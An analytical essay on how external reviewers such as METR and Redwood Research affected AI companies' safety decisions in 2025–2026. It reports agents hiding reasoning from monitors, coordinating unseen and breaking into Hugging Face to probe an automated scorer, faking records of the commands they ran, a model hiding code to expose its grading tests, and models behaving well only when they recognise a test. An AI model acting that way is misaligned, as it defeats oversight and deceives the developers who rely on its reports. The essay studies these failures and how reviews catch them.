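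Anthropic published two reviews with the report, an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and one by METR. METR received a draft of the internal review early in its work, so any agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic shared the unredacted report, sample data from its alignment tests and written answers to METR's questions. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that training had not penalised the model for reasoning about misbehaviour. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers.

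The list produced the review's clearest effect. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to disguise its reasoning from monitors. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later explained publicly how it had dealt with the problem.

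METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a deceptive motive would have shown up. METR replied that the model might pursue a bad goal or recognise a test almost by instinct, without putting it into words. It therefore thought that Anthropic trusted its alignment tests too much. METR still considered the risk low, largely because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. That reason becomes weaker with each more capable model, so the dispute mattered more for Anthropic's later models.

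An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 were new. At least 11 of the original issues were therefore gone, either because Anthropic had fixed them or because METR had dropped them. These counts can't be used to calculate the share of METR's points that Anthropic acted on, because METR also raised points in conversation that it didn't count.

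Anthropic probably wouldn't have corrected its statement about training pressure when it did without METR, because it had already answered the question and looked again only when METR pressed. METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure in future, and Anthropic suggested steps towards doing so. Those steps may have changed how it trained later models, but the review doesn't identify a training run that they affected.

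### Later reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the second version, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match it. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR again accepted that the risk was low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested weakened the alignment assessment. If the summary is right, METR's main objection from 2025 still applied to the next report.

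In a more practical exercise at about the same time, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR (2026) reported in March that he had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had already patched. None severely undermined the main claims of the sabotage report. Anthropic's staff might have found the same flaws eventually, but Rein's work at least let the company fix them sooner.

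METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. After an exchange with the company, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

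The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic rated this risk as low in its August report, but with less confidence than before because its best tests had become too easy for its models. The post describes the rating as unchanged, although METR had described the February rating as "very low". If Anthropic did raise the rating between February and August, METR's criticism is one possible reason.

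Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and worsened its rating for known chemical and biological threats. It made the second change after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content. Any review of the earlier assessment must have missed the gap.

### A dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for when AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August the company said it hadn't reached the threshold.

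METR spent 11 weeks checking this, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with researchers. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

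Anthropic was less certain in private than in public that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and listed a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

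With uncertainty this wide, a difference of 0.03 has no practical meaning, but it can determine whether a company's commitments apply. A better rule would require the protections once there is a substantial chance the company has crossed the threshold, so nobody would have a reason to argue about rounding.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its scaling policy, along with new safety and security measures. METR's Ajeya Cotra already interprets the findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

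If Anthropic comes to agree with Cotra and introduces its protections earlier, this would be the best example so far of a review changing what a company does. But METR would deserve only part of the credit, because Anthropic invited the review expecting progress to keep accelerating, and its private estimate was already close to the threshold.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster. That is a real danger, and METR did at least publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

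### Warnings about agents inside companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies told METR how they used their internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. Each company also received a private report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

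It is hard to identify a decision that followed from this warning. METR published it on 19 May, between the two signs of trouble in OpenAI's training runs that month. In July, OpenAI's agents cooperated for days without the company understanding what they were doing. The warning was therefore broadly right, but it and OpenAI's own evidence were not enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the warning was a general one about four companies, so OpenAI's engineers couldn't have learned from it which server to fix.

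In a later exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), the two reviewers could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. Their 61-page internal report described several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked this.

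The exercise began on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The company was already expanding its monitoring, so it would probably have improved the system anyway. It is safer to credit the two researchers with finding particular weaknesses than with making OpenAI willing to fix them.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

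Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, working from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers found that DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm. They supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

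The reviewers' most interesting objection was that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI model would need comparable skill. The reviewers gave two counterexamples in which nobody needed to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

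The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both it and the CrowdStrike failure were accidents rather than sabotage. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one change can pass through ordinary controls and do severe harm. This weakens DeepMind's premise, though it doesn't show that Gemini could have done the same.

The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind hadn't shown that the model was performing as well as it could.

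Barrett and colleagues don't report any changes DeepMind made in response to their review. They couldn't establish whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini or was only a research exercise. If it was only research, criticizing it for lacking the documents a deployment decision would need is a little harsh. The review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on the model's published description, so it couldn't have affected the original decision. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for what was missing, instead of spending time filling the gaps themselves.

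### The Hugging Face investigation

Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, conducted an investigation for OpenAI into the break-in at Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had planned a two-day visit starting on 29 July. They spent six days on site, because the company invited them back twice after they raised questions about its data and pointed out gaps. Their criticism therefore improved the evidence while the investigation was still under way.

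The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't read all this in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The records weren't fully trustworthy either. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command, though only on a small scale.

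The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test, which would be the simplest explanation. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Removing the impossible tasks would therefore have done more to prevent the attack than securing the answers, which would have left the agents' reason to attack in place.

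OpenAI did not let the investigators examine the earlier incidents in training, the company's response or its planned repairs, so they couldn't say why training had continued after the warnings in May. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder.

METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its judgement when it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but even an unpaid reviewer can have a reason to be gentle, because it depends on companies for future invitations.

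### Why OpenAI held back

The best candidates for a training or release decision changed by internal review are both from OpenAI. In August 2026 the company was holding back its largest frontier reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which thezvi described in a headline as "insufficiently aligned". Somebody at OpenAI must have assessed the risks in both cases. But the company's rules don't require it to publish its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers proposed these decisions, supported them or learned of them afterwards.

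The incident seems to have been the main reason for the August hold, since the warning signs in May had not stopped OpenAI from training and testing. In August there was also a victim outside the company and a great deal of publicity. But the break-in also revealed that the agents were more dangerous than the signs in May had suggested, so the two months are not fully comparable. The outside investigators were at OpenAI during this period, and what they said in private may have influenced how long the hold lasted.

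*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the working time OpenAI recorded for safety and alignment research rose by 77% from January to September. Growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the break-in, which also suggests that the incident contributed to the increase.

Internal testing is a more likely reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, since companies usually learn about poor alignment by testing a model. But the same results might not have stopped a release before July. In the model of a review's value, testing affects the chance of noticing a danger, and an incident can raise the heed rate. Political pressure could also raise it. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace and six companies signed the White House Accord, so OpenAI's leaders had several reasons to appear careful.

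Anthropic said that its six-week delay to pretraining was independent of any safety incident. The delay could have resulted from internal review, METR's finding of faster progress, Amodei's public position or ordinary planning. It would help outsiders judge between these explanations if Anthropic published the recommendation its leaders received and the date they received it.

Even that would cover only a decision to be cautious. To estimate how much review matters, a researcher would also need cases where reviewers objected and the company went ahead, and cases where reviewers approved a run that later went wrong. The published cases probably give too favourable a picture, because outsiders need a company's cooperation to conduct this kind of review, and a company that expects bad findings can decline.

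### Too few reviewers

The same few people appear in several of these cases. Cotra, for example, helped investigate OpenAI in August and commented on Anthropic's acceleration in November. On 20 November 2026, METR listed nine reports on individual models from 2025 and only two from 2026. It had probably moved staff to longer assessments of whole companies, which address more important questions but leave less time for each new model.

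Money was an obvious constraint until recently. In November 2025, METR was seeking funding for all its main areas of work (METR 2025). After donors made large commitments in 2026, METR may now mainly lack people who can do the work and whom companies will trust with their secrets. Smaller groups may still be short of money. Barrett's team reviewed DeepMind's safety case part time, and some of its members had never worked on one.

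Reviewers also depend on companies for computing power. Credits worth $400,000 for one short investigation would be a large expense for most non-profits, and a developer that supplies them can limit how much analysis a reviewer does.

### Models that undermine their tests

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the model cheated too often for a reliable answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

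A careful evaluator can often find out how a model cheated to inflate its score. But if a model recognises a test, it may simply behave well until the test ends, leaving the evaluator nothing to find. In its 2025 review, METR recommended measuring whether models can tell a test from real use, including after training them to do so. This would show how much to trust good behaviour in a test, but not how the model behaves elsewhere.

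The tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Training moves faster than reports

Reviewers typically publish long after the period they studied.

| Subject of the review | State of affairs described | Published | Delay |
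|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Up to 13 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 44 days |
| Agents inside four companies | Up to 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | Up to 21 July 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 93 days |
| Automated research at Anthropic | Models of 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | April 2026 | About 10 months |

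A company may learn the findings earlier, as OpenAI did in August, but it continues developing models during the review. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, around the time of METR's 11-week assessment.

A small team can closely examine only a small part of a training run, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose six reviewers work for 11 weeks, or 330 person-days, and spend half that time on interviews, documents and writing, leaving 165 person-days to examine checkpoints. If the run saves a checkpoint every six hours, it produces 308 in those 11 weeks. If examining one carefully takes five person-days, the team can examine 33, or about 11%.

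Those 33 checkpoints would be about 56 hours apart if spread evenly. If a model behaved badly for only 24 hours before engineers repaired the fault, the team would have about a 43% chance of examining a checkpoint from that period. The team could improve its chances by starting with the developer's log of faults and repairs, if the log was complete.

AI agents could help by screening every checkpoint. If people then needed only half a day to check each result, they could cover all 308 in 154 person-days. But agents that fail to recognise a fault in one checkpoint will probably miss the same fault in the next three, so the team could review every checkpoint and still overlook it. Reviewers would need to plant known faults in some checkpoints to find out how many the agents catch.

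Embedded assessors may reduce the delay because they can raise concerns during training. However, OpenAI's assessors had not yet reported when thezvi discussed them in late November 2026.
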